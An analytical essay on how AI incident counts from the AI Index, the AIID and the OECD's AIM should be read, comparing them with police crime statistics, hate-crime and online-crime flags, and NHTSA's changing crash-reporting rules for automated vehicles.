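The AI Index has changed its source of incident data once. In the 2023 edition, *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) used AIAAIC, which had 260 incidents and controversies for 2021, 26 times as many as for 2012. The chart stopped at 2021 because AIAAIC takes a long time to vet new entries. A year later, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) switched to the AIID, which the Index has used since.

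| Edition | Database | Latest year | Total | Year before | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 | not stated | 26-fold since 2012 |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 | about 93 (implied) | 32.3% |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 | about 149 (implied) | 56.4% |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 | 233 | 55% |

In the headline totals, AI incidents fall by half between 2021 and 2023 and then triple by 2025. The fall comes from the switch from AIAAIC to the AIID. For 2021, the AIID had fewer than 100 entries and AIAAIC had at least 2.6 times as many, partly because AIAAIC also lists controversies.

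The switch is easy to miss in republished versions. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charted the AIID series under a title that fits AIAAIC. The text beneath the chart still gave two examples from the edition of the Index that used AIAAIC data, a deepfake of President Zelenskyy and the monitoring of prisoners' calls. The update, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), kept "controversies" in the title.

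The long-run increases deserve less weight than the yearly changes. Ngo's 26-fold rise starts in 2012, and Reuel found a more than twentyfold rise in the AIID since 2013. But AIAAIC began in 2019 and the AIID opened to the public in 2020, so somebody had to find the earlier incidents retrospectively. An incident from 2012 that journalists barely covered, or that nobody remembered seven years later, had little chance of being recorded.

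### How the base year changes the growth rate

Because of backfilling, each year's AIID total depends on when someone reads it. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. In the next edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149.

The 2024 total grew too. By 2 July 2025, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) was showing 265 incidents for that year. Yet the 2026 edition of the Index still used 233. The growth rate therefore depends on which version of the earlier year goes into the calculation:

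| Years compared | Earlier year as first published | Earlier year as later revised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 123 to 233, up 89% | 149 to 233, up 56% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 233 to 362, up 55% | 265 to 362, up 37% |

Growth in the Index's incident count slowed, from 89% to 55% using first-published bases or from 56% to 37% using revised ones. The Index's two latest growth rates, 56% and 55%, don't show this slowdown because the first uses a revised base and the second uses a first-published one.

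The first column is probably the fairer comparison, because it gives both years about the same time to collect late reports. If the 2025 total grows by 14%, as the 2024 total did, it will reach about 412, and the rise over 265 will again be 55%. So 55% is a reasonable figure for the growth in records, even though the Index seems to have arrived at it by not updating an old number.

The Index's count for 2025 is still only approximate. According to Voice&Data (2026), researchers at Cybernews counted 346 AIID incidents for that year, 16 fewer than the Index, possibly because they read the database earlier. Stanford HAI says in a footnote that it relies on the AIID because of its "reliability and stable incident records", but in the next footnote it warns that the totals change, including those for previous years.

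The Index describes other weaknesses fairly openly. The 2023 and 2024 editions both said that tracking had improved as awareness grew, so older incidents may be underreported. In 2025 Reuel wrote that greater familiarity with AI "may also be driving more frequent reporting". The 2026 caveats are mostly about coverage, which HAI calls "skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents". If constant, that skew would distort the level more than the trend. The earlier warnings about awareness matter more for growth rates, but people who quote the headline number tend to omit them.

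### Whether two rising databases confirm each other

AIM is much larger than the AIID. It added more incidents in January 2026 than the AIID had for all of 2025, even with hazards excluded from the Index's search. If counts rise in two such different databases, the increases may look like independent confirmation.

But AIM and the AIID both depend mainly on the news. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events every year, and the press covers 100 of them in one year and 150 in the next. If AIM records 80% of the covered events and the AIID records 20%, AIM's count rises from 80 to 120 and the AIID's from 20 to 30. Both counts grow by half, though the number of harmful events is the same.

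The agreement does help rule out some explanations. A change at one database, such as longer hours by the AIID's editors or a looser classifier for the OECD's AIM, can't raise the other's count. If both series rise over several years, the cause is probably something they share, either more harm or more coverage of it. The OECD's remark that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news fits an increase in coverage, but doesn't rule out an increase in harm.

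The January peak, a third above the six-month average, is also weak evidence because it may count the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok several times. Booth reports that an update in late December let users sexualise images of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, the British media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature. With AIM's four-day window, each of these developments could have become a separate incident, and nobody seems to have checked how many did.

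AIM's incidents also include general reports that don't describe a single event. In mid-July 2026, three of the ten latest incidents on the OECD's front page were a warning about scams aimed at World Cup fans, a European Commission report on risks to children, and an article about a worldwide surge in fraud.

The AIID's recent growth is also rather uneven when measured by date of entry. Atherton gives the incident numbers for August to October 2025 as 1153 to 1253, a range of 101. The totals for the next two quarters were similar, so the pace barely changed for nine months before it jumped in the summer of 2026.

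### How much better recording would explain the rise

If exposure, harm per use and records per event all stay the same, the count can go from 233 to 362 only if the inclusion probability rises by the same factor:

p₂/p₁ = 362/233 = 1.55

If the AIID recorded 10% of harmful events in 2024, there were 2,330 of them. Recording 15.5% of the same number in 2025 would produce 362 records, with no extra harm at all. The break-even change depends on the starting point:

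| Share of harmful events recorded in 2024 | Share needed in 2025 if harm did not change |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 65% or more | impossible, since it would exceed 100% |

Nobody knows the real share, but it must be tiny for most kinds of harm. The estimate of harmful chatbot conversations by Mengesha and colleagues implies that the AIID had fewer than one matching entry per million such conversations in 2024 and three per million in 2025. That rise is far larger than the break-even calculation requires.

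A 55% change in one year would be very large for police statistics. In England and Wales, the 1998 counting rules added 14% to recorded crime, and the 2002 recording standard added 10%. Police there were already recording most of the crimes that victims reported to them, which limited how much a new standard could add. A database that captures 1% of harm could grow much more from a change in recording before it reached a similar limit.

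The calculation supports real growth for harms that nearly always become records. For example, if the AIID already captured 80% of fatal robotaxi crashes and its count of them rose by 55%, better recording could not account for all of the rise. The rest would have to come from more crashes or more records per crash. This is a good reason to look at kinds of harm separately.

Better recording and more harm could both have contributed to the increase. If harm grew by 25%, the inclusion probability would only have to rise from 10% to 12.4% to produce the same count. Some such mixture seems more likely than either extreme, but we can't work out how much each contributed from the total alone.

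### The case that harm is really growing

The strongest evidence for real growth is how fast people have taken up AI. From partial data, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly users of chatbots in the United States rose sevenfold, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. For chatbot harm to stay flat over that period, harm per user would have had to fall by 86%. Safeguards did improve, but it is very unlikely that they improved by just enough in every area to cancel out the growth in use.

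Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compared incidents and usage more broadly. Their report proposes ways to insure AI agents, and they wanted something like the number of road deaths per mile driven. They combined four kinds of incident data for 2023 to 2025:

- AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, content moderation and reports of child abuse material;
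- similar figures from Anthropic, including banned accounts;
- lawsuits over such systems.

The index of incidents rose 3.8-fold, while the index of usage, built from user numbers, messages, computing volume and companies' spending, rose about 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell clearly in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series.

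A fall in incidents per use is compatible with a large rise in total harm, even though it looks like good news about safety. If the incident index tracked harm exactly, total harm would have nearly quadrupled while each use became much safer.

But the index doesn't track harm exactly, because banned accounts and removed content include harms that a company prevented, and a company that spends more on detection will find more violations. Trout and colleagues also say that missing 2023 data weaken the comparison. The only pair of series from a single company suggests a far smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

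The lawsuits are useful because a court filing does not depend on press coverage. The number of lawsuits roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the AIID incidents in the study roughly doubled. But lawyers may have become more eager to sue over AI, and the search terms included the names of training datasets, so the series includes copyright disputes as well as injuries.

Trout and colleagues also question the usual assumption that reporting has improved. They suspect that AIID coverage is falling behind because journalists lose interest in AI failures as these become routine. If they are right, the AIID's 55% understates the growth in harm. Harm per use would also have fallen by less than their own ratio suggests, since missing records would account for some of the apparent fall.

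New kinds of harm are a second reason to think the growth is real. Better recording can explain a rise only if the harm was already happening. Before chatbots became popular in late 2022, very few people could have come to harm after months of conversation with one, so such cases must have become more common between 2021 and 2025, however poor the records are. Convincing deepfake videos that anyone can make cheaply must also have become more common. Deepfakes have made up almost a third of the AIID's yearly incidents since the start of 2023, according to The National.

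The breakdown by type is harder to explain by a general increase in press interest. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, and that incidents involving people's interactions with chatbots rose in 2025. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell that year. If journalists had become more interested in AI harm in general, all of these categories should have risen. Reporters may have moved from one subject to another, and a language model that had not been fully validated sorted the incidents. Still, the eightfold rise took only three years and was in the area where the tools improved most, so it probably reflects some real growth.

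Some of the new harm may have replaced older harm. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice today might have used an ordinary phone call in 2020, in which case AI incidents go up but the number of victims may not.

Confirmed cases also set a lower bound on harm. A rise in confirmed cases proves that harm grew only if the later count exceeds the largest number of cases that could have occurred in the earlier year. That condition is easy to meet for a technology that hardly anyone used in the earlier year, but almost impossible to check for biased credit scoring, which has gone on undetected for much longer.

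Finally, counts can miss growth in scale. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the January scandal, or about 160,000 a day. An incident database might count them all as one event or a handful. Counts also give every incident the same weight, so they can't show an increase in severity. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025.

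### What companies report in a survey

The AI Index contains one source that doesn't depend on news coverage. In 2024 and 2025, HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, using the OECD's definition. In both years 8% said yes. Those organisations also said how many incidents they had had:

| Incidents in the organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
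|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

Stanford HAI describes this as an increase in the number of incidents. Many affected companies moved from one or two incidents to between three and five, but fewer had ten or more, which lowers the average. If we use the middle of each range and assume the top group averaged 12 incidents, the average per affected company rises from 4.3 to 4.4. If the top group averaged 20, it falls from 5.2 to 5.0. The survey is therefore better evidence that more companies had several incidents than that companies had more incidents in total.

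The survey shows roughly constant harm, while the AIID rose 55% over the same two years. Like a victimisation survey, it doesn't depend on newspaper coverage. However, it covers a narrow part of the problem. A company may not know about a biased decision by its own software, and its managers won't count a pensioner who loses her savings to a deepfake or a teenager who confides in a chatbot. The AIID has grown most in these areas. The survey also left out China.

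The respondents' other answers were mixed. The share who said that responsible AI policies had reduced incidents rose from 17% to 25%. Managers have reason to think well of their own policies, but the increase doesn't suggest that companies saw a surge in incidents.

### Harmful chatbot conversations

The most detailed attempt to measure one kind of harm directly is the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbots and self-harm. In that estimate, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. The harm here is a bad response, whether or not the user later came to physical harm. The result depends on a chain of assumptions:

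1. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the missing months by assuming steady growth.
2. They took 18% of these users to be American and scaled the result up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025 for users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
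4. They assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares come from OpenAI's tests of different models on difficult conversations.
5. They applied the same percentages to every other company's chatbots.

This estimate keeps the 0.15% constant, so exposure grows only as fast as the number of users. Actual exposure may have grown faster. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If people also became more likely to confide in chatbots about suicide, exposure more than tripled and total harm grew faster than estimated.

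The fall in the harmful share comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, which measure how models answered hard cases. The 60% may be too high for ordinary conversations, but the trend depends on whether the improvement was as large in real use as in the tests. Mengesha and colleagues say their estimate of each year's harm could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which is more than the estimated 1.7-fold rise.

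The yearly totals also don't show that harm fell in late 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 a week by July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December as the newer models replaced older ones. Harm was higher in 2025 as a whole than in 2024, but by December it was back to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

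Even that recovery depends on the other companies having improved as much as OpenAI. By late 2025, ChatGPT had about 60% of the market. If the remaining 40% of conversations still had a harmful response 60% of the time, the December figure would be about 105,000 a week, more than three times the January 2024 level. As of May 2026, Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had not published how many of its users have such conversations.

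## What the absence of a legal category changes

If someone forces a window in Leeds and steals a laptop, the Theft Act 1968 determines whether that was a burglary, and national counting rules determine how many records the police make of it. No law determines whether a chatbot's bad advice belongs in the AIID. Each database's editors decide what to include, except at AIM, which uses a language model. Some laws now define AI incidents for particular purposes, such as the reports developers must make to regulators, but none of them governs what the public databases record.

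### How the two kinds of count differ

Only certain bodies can add to recorded crime in England and Wales. As the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) explains, 43 territorial police forces and the British Transport Police supply the data, the Home Office collates them, and the ONS publishes the totals. The AI databases differ on almost every point:

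| | Recorded crime in England and Wales | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the category | Criminal law | Each database's own definition and rules |
| Records per event | Home Office Counting Rules | Editors' judgement, or merging software |
| Who makes the records | 44 police forces | A few editors, or software that reads the news |
| How the rules change | Usually on a published date | Mostly through many small decisions, though AIM's software changes in steps |
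| What an auditor can check | Compliance with the law and national rules | Compliance with the database's own rules |
| Second measure | Victimisation survey, for many offences | None for the same category |

### Changes without a date

In 2023 the Home Office stopped requiring police to record a second crime alongside stalking, harassment or coercive behaviour. Recorded numbers of some lesser offences fell the next year, and statisticians could attribute the fall to the rule change. For example, the Home Office's *Hate crime, England and Wales, year ending March 2025* (2025) reports a 36% fall in malicious communications aimed at people because of their sexual orientation, from 1,547 offences to 997.

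The AIID's growing rule set has few such dates. Paeth and colleagues write that the editors developed their guidelines over years, as technologies changed, new harms appeared and the editors discussed hard cases. Any of those discussions could have slightly changed which incidents they accepted afterwards. If they accepted 5% more incidents each year with no change in harm, the yearly count would be 28% higher after five years. That is slightly more than the combined effect of the 1998 and 2002 changes to police recording. But no single year's increase would stand out, because the database adds about 360 incidents a year and chance alone often moves a total of that size by 5%.

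An analyst can split the police series at April 1998 and April 2002 and compare years only within each part. This doesn't work for gradual drift, because there is no date at which to split the series.

Police recording practice also drifts, as it did for about nine years after 2003/04, but researchers could detect this by comparing the police figures with a survey.

### What an auditor can check

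The 2014 police inspection could estimate how many crimes were missing from police records because the law and the counting rules determine which reports the police should have recorded.

An auditor can check an AI incident database only against the database's own rules. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits to find misclassified entries and entries that don't meet the stated criteria. One of its examples is an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. The paper judges that this entry doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. But AIAAIC also collects controversies, so its staff weren't wrong to list the case. The two organisations count different things, and no court or regulator is responsible for deciding which is right.

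Checking consistency is useful, but it can't show whether the entries describe real harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The reports didn't show whether this was the wrong decision, so the researchers assumed that it was and that the owner suffered significant harm. They also assumed the worst in other unclear cases, and an auditor could confirm that they followed this rule without being able to tell whether the assumed harm was real.

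Some facts may be impossible to establish. Paeth and colleagues point out that saying an AI system caused a harm means saying the harm would not have happened without it, and often nobody can know that. They also report that annotators applying a detailed list of AI harms to the AIID kept disagreeing after repeated revisions to the definitions and examples, partly because of their different cultural and personal experiences. Police officers disagree about evidence too, but a court can eventually rule on whether a disputed act was a fraud.

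### Why no victimisation survey covers AI incidents

People can answer a crime survey without knowing the law. Interviewers ask them whether anyone broke into their home or hit them, and statisticians sort the answers into offences. A survey of AI incidents would also need to establish that AI was involved, and victims often can't tell.

The survey would also have to choose a definition of an incident. If it used the OECD's, it would leave out near misses that the AIID counts, so a gap between the survey and the AIID could reflect the difference in definition as well as missing records. The closest existing survey is the AI Index's survey of business leaders, which uses the OECD's definition but covers only incidents that organisations know about.

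### AI as an attribute of other harms

Most AI incidents are also incidents of another kind. A scam that uses a deepfake is legally fraud, and an arrest based on a wrong face-recognition match is a wrongful arrest. The victim or the police may describe the harm without mentioning AI, and then a reporter or editor has to label it an AI incident.

The incidents that Li and colleagues studied fit this description fairly well. Most resulted from how people used generative AI, with malicious use a common cause, and most harmed someone other than the user. Impersonation and identity theft are much older than generative AI. The sample comes from public databases, so it may not represent all harm. Some incidents also don't fit the description. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, for example, the AI system's output is the harmful act and no human offender is involved.

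When AI is an attribute, the number of AI records depends on three quantities:

AI records = harms × share involving AI × share of those that someone labels and records

Suppose a country has 10,000 frauds a year, and 1,000 of them use a cloned voice. If reporters and editors identify and record 2% of the cloned-voice frauds, the database gains 20 incidents. If they identify and record 3% the next year, it gains 30. AI fraud seems to have grown by half, although criminals committed the same number of frauds with the same tools. People can also mislabel incidents as AI, for instance by calling a video a deepfake when someone made it with ordinary editing software.

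### Police flags for hate crime

Police in England and Wales also add labels to offences, such as "hate crime", which is not the name of any single offence. Police, prosecutors and other agencies agreed in 2007 to define a hate crime as any criminal offence that the victim or anyone else perceives as motivated by hostility or prejudice towards a personal characteristic. Officers flag these offences under five headings: race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity. In 56% of cases the offence is racially or religiously aggravated under a statute, so the law already marks it as a hate crime, while the other 44% are identified as hate crimes only by the flag.

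Excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded hate crimes rose fourfold, from 31,844 in the year to March 2013 to 128,485 in the year to March 2022. The Home Office thinks the main cause was better recording. Police recorded more of the underlying offences after the critical 2014 inspection, and officers became better at recognising hate crime.

Inspection figures show that the share of reported violence that police record rose from 66.9% in 2014 to 93.6% in 2023–25, which would raise the count by 40%. Public order offences make up about half of hate crimes, and the Home Office thinks their recording improved similarly. If so, better recording leaves a factor of roughly 2.9 unexplained (4.03 ÷ 1.40). The rest must come from more flagging, more victims going to the police, and any real growth in hate crime, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

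The victimisation survey helps only a little. It puts hate crime at about 176,000 incidents a year, similar to the last estimate before the pandemic, but that comparison doesn't go back to 2013. Statisticians had to combine three years of interviews to get a reliable figure, and the survey leaves out many public order offences because they have no specific victim.

The effect of a change in how a flag works can be measured more directly in London. Under the Metropolitan Police's old computer system, officers could put several offences in one report. If they flagged one as a hate crime, the system flagged all the others too. In February 2024 the force moved to a system that keeps a separate record for each offence, and the extra flags disappeared.

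The Met's figures can be worked out by subtracting the other forces' figures from the national totals in the Home Office bulletin and on a government page, *Victims of racial and religious hate crime*. The Met's hate crimes fell 21%, from about 27,400 in the year to March 2024 to about 21,600 a year later, while the other forces recorded a rise of 2%. Part of the Met's fall may be real, because the earlier year included a spike in offences against Jewish people after the Israel–Hamas war began. Measured from 2022/23, before that spike, the fall is about 12%.

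According to the Home Office, the Met had counted its total crimes correctly, and only the number flagged as hate crimes was wrong. The Home Office now says that police figures have not provided reliable trends in hate crime since 2014, although they are a good measure of the demand that hate crime places on the police.

### Police flags for online crime

The flag for online crime is even more like an AI label, because it records the technology the offender used. It has been compulsory since April 2015. The Justice Inspectorates' *Do the police know the scale of digital crime* quotes the original test, under which officers flag an offence if they believe, on the balance of probability, that someone committed it at least partly through a computer or similar device. Use of the flag varied widely between forces. In a parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office said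 that officers probably used it too little and that the flagged share was likely to rise.

It did rise. A Home Office minister, Phillips (2026), in *Offences against Children*, gave Parliament figures for obscene publications offences, which serve as a proxy for indecent images of children:

| Year to September | Offences flagged as online | Flagged share | All such offences (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
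| 2023 | 26,024 | 64% | about 40,700 |
| 2024 | 28,269 | 71% | about 39,800 |
| 2025 | 32,191 | 75% | about 42,900 |

Flagged offences rose 24% in two years, but the total rose only about 6%, so most of the apparent growth in online offending came from a larger share of offences being flagged. Some offenders may have moved online, but in April 2024 the Home Office also introduced a national service to improve flagging and clarified that officers should flag offences committed by text message or through calls on online platforms. Phillips warned that the years are not comparable.

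This calculation is possible because the police also count the offences they don't flag. The AIID includes a fraud only if somebody linked it to AI, so its records can't show whether AI's share of fraud is growing or people are just applying the label more often.

### What people call AI

The meaning of the label "AI" also changes. The AIID's older incidents include gender bias in Google Translate and an offensive translation that Facebook provided for the King of Thailand's birthday ceremony. Machine translation is now so ordinary that a reporter might describe a similar mistake as a bad translation without mentioning AI. Companies also now sell many kinds of software as AI, so newspapers that would have called a fault in a benefits calculator a computer error in 2012 may call it an AI error in 2026.

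These changes affect the count in opposite directions, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Editors can reduce the problem by looking at how a system works instead of what the press calls it, but they first have to come across the report. AIM depends more on the label, because it considers only events that a news service has tagged with AI-related terms.

Criminal law is less affected by this. Stealing a phone is theft under a statute written before mobile phones existed. The online flag is an exception, because the Home Office had to clarify after nine years that it covered text messages.

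### How far the law fixes crime figures

Some sociologists would say this contrast overstates the role of the law. Kitsuse and Cicourel argued in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963) that the organisations that compile crime rates also produce them. What makes people commit crimes may differ from what makes officials record them. A crime rate is direct evidence only of the latter, so on this view a rise in recorded theft is first of all evidence about the police.

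Donald Black found support for this in *Production of Crime Rates* (1970), which drew on observations of police meeting complainants in three American cities. Whether an officer wrote a crime report depended partly on how serious the offence was in law. It also depended on whether the complainant wanted the police to act, how well the complainant knew the suspect, how much deference the complainant showed the officer, and the complainant's social class. Black found no evidence of racial discrimination in the decision to write a report. If a complainant's deference can determine whether a theft is recorded, the legal definition of theft only partly explains the number of thefts recorded.

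*The Politics of Police Reporting in Indianapolis, 1948-1978* (Selke and Pepinsky, 1982) describes an extreme case. In January 1957 the city's police chief visited Kansas City and came back determined to make his force more responsive to the public. Recorded thefts of car accessories, mostly hubcaps, rose from 36 in 1956 to 1,020 in 1957. Actual thefts are very unlikely to have risen 28-fold in a year. Rates for all the major offences in the FBI's crime index rose in 1957–58 except car theft, which Selke and Pepinsky thought was unaffected by the politics of reporting.

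More recent evidence from England supports this. The criminologist Tim Hope, in *The Effect of ‘Third Party’ Pressure on Police Crime Recording Practice*, describes recorded crime as a measure of police output. In one large police area in 2000, about two in three calls about burglary or theft led to a crime record, but only about one in six calls about violence did. Hope suggests this is partly because insurers usually require policyholders to report thefts. He also suspects that police recorded some robberies as thefts from the person when the government set targets for reducing robbery. He inferred this from trends in the two offences, without checking individual records.

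The same researchers also found limits to agencies' influence. In Black's study, the seriousness of an offence affected whether police recorded it, and in Indianapolis the pressures that changed the figures for other offences did not change those for car theft. *Producing Official Crimes* (Maxfield, Lewis and Szoc, 1980) found that the race and income of Chicago neighbourhoods did not explain differences in police recording, and that police classified events as crimes more uniformly for some offences than for others.

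Kitsuse and Cicourel were largely right about totals, since the history of police recording in England and Wales shows that two forces can apply the same law and produce very different figures. But the law also lets outsiders find errors in those figures. An inspector can show that a force should have recorded a particular assault, and researchers can survey people about assaults that never reached the police. Regular national victimisation surveys, which began only after both papers appeared, weaken the claim that official rates reflect only what officials do.

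The argument applies more strongly to AI incidents, because the organisations that produce the count also define the category. The remaining difference between crime counts and AI incident counts is mostly in how easily outsiders can detect and correct errors. That difference is large for car theft and much smaller for hate crimes that are identified by a flag. AI incident counts are therefore more like counts of flagged crimes than crime counts in general, except that the police also have a count of unflagged cases and AI incident databases do not.

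### Which way editors' judgement might drift

If editors' standards change gradually, it would help to know in which direction. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of how people apply a category when examples become more or less common. In the first, 22 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

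The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for consistency. It also appeared with more complex judgements. People playing members of an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical proposals became rare. When the researchers made blue dots more common in another study, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

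The last result suggests that AIID editors might become stricter as serious AI incidents become more common. They would reject borderline cases that they once accepted, and the count would understate the growth in harm. But editors see only the reports submitted to them. If weak reports increase faster than strong ones, clear incidents become a smaller share of the queue, and editors might loosen their standard even while serious incidents are increasing. The AIID's queue did fill with unsuitable reports in 2022, although its editors responded by creating a separate category for them.

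Feedback is one good reason to doubt that the finding transfers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without telling people after each answer whether they were right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback became looser about what counted as blue, as before, but people with feedback became stricter. AIID editors can hear objections from colleagues and submitters, but nobody can give them a correct answer because no law supplies one, so in this respect they are more like the people without feedback.

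The two tasks are quite different in other respects. Each dot appeared for half a second, while editors can reread the articles, consult a written guide and discuss a case for days. The range of AI harms has also widened, from mistranslations to chatbots accused of encouraging suicide. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reviews evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when examples become more varied as they become rarer. It also cites studies that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so it may depend on what people are judging.

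The experiments therefore show that a conscientious editor's standard could shift without the editor noticing, but they don't show which way it would shift at the AIID. AIM is less prone to this kind of drift because it uses a fixed language model that classifies each event separately, without information about how common incidents were last month. Its standard should change mainly when the OECD changes the model or its instructions.

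## Where law does define an AI incident

A few laws define particular kinds of AI incident and require companies to report them. The resulting counts are much more like police figures, because the thresholds are written down and changes to them are dated. The best example so far is a US order on car crashes.

### The crash-reporting order

On 29 June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It requires named companies to report crashes involving either of two technologies. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before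 it.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved reporting to a new website without changing the criteria, according to a footnote in NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting* (2021). The second took effect on 15 May 2023 and mostly changed deadlines. The third, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed which crashes companies must report. The table shows how long a company has to report each kind of crash.

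| Crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | Not reportable |
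| Other automated-driving crash, damage over $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Same, damage of $1,000 or less, automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Same, damage of $1,000 or less, another vehicle hit the automated one | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable |

The 2025 amendment also narrowed the rule on pedestrians and cyclists. Companies previously had to report a crash if a cyclist had allegedly caused it, for example by making a car swerve into a parked van. Now they have to report such a crash only if a vehicle hits the cyclist or the crash is reportable for another reason.

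Almost no changes widened the reporting requirement. The 2021 order did not define "engaged", but NHTSA now treats a system as engaged even if an attempt to switch it on failed, so a few more crashes may have become reportable. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the second amendment also formalised several things that NHTSA already required in practice. Even where law defines an incident, then, practice can change before the document does.

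### The counts before and after June 2025

Before the third amendment, the number of reported crashes was rising fast. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an NHTSA presentation, counted 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with automated driving systems up to June 2025, after removing duplicates. Dividing his yearly figures by the number of months gives these averages:

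| Period | Crashes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | 65 | 11 |
| 2022 | 148 | 12 |
| 2023 | 295 | 25 |
| 2024 | 495 | 41 |
| January to June 2025 | 434 | 72 |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of robotaxi insurance pricing, found 648 crashes in the NHTSA file for June 2025 to April 2026, after the change. That is just over 60 a month. Adding this figure to the table would make it look as if four years of growth had ended in the summer of 2025 and crashes had fallen by about a seventh.

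The two figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the amendment. The 648 crashes involve only Waymo, in four metropolitan areas, while the earlier figures cover every company in the country. The later count also leaves out low-damage crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo car.

Wiacek's breakdown by type gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In 911 of his 1,437 crashes, or 63%, another vehicle ran into the back of the automated one, sideswiped it or backed into it. These are the crashes that can now go unreported if the damage is $1,000 or less and nothing more serious happened. If a third of them qualified, the count would fall by 21% even if nothing changed on the roads. The true share could be quite different, because sensors on automated cars are expensive and a light knock can easily do more than $1,000 of damage.

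The amendment can also hide growth in crashes. Suppose robotaxis have 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rules and 79 under the new ones. If companies then drive 27% more miles at the same risk per mile, the count returns to 100. A reader who missed the amendment would see more driving with no more crashes and conclude that the cars had become about a fifth safer per mile. This mistake would be easy to make because mileage is growing quickly. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, according to the insurance study.

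Waymo (2025) warned in the release notes for its public safety data that its counts of all crashes before and after the amendment are not directly comparable, and said it would stop comparing them with human drivers' crashes. No data on human drivers follow the amended rule, under which a small bump counts if the car hit something but not if something hit the car.

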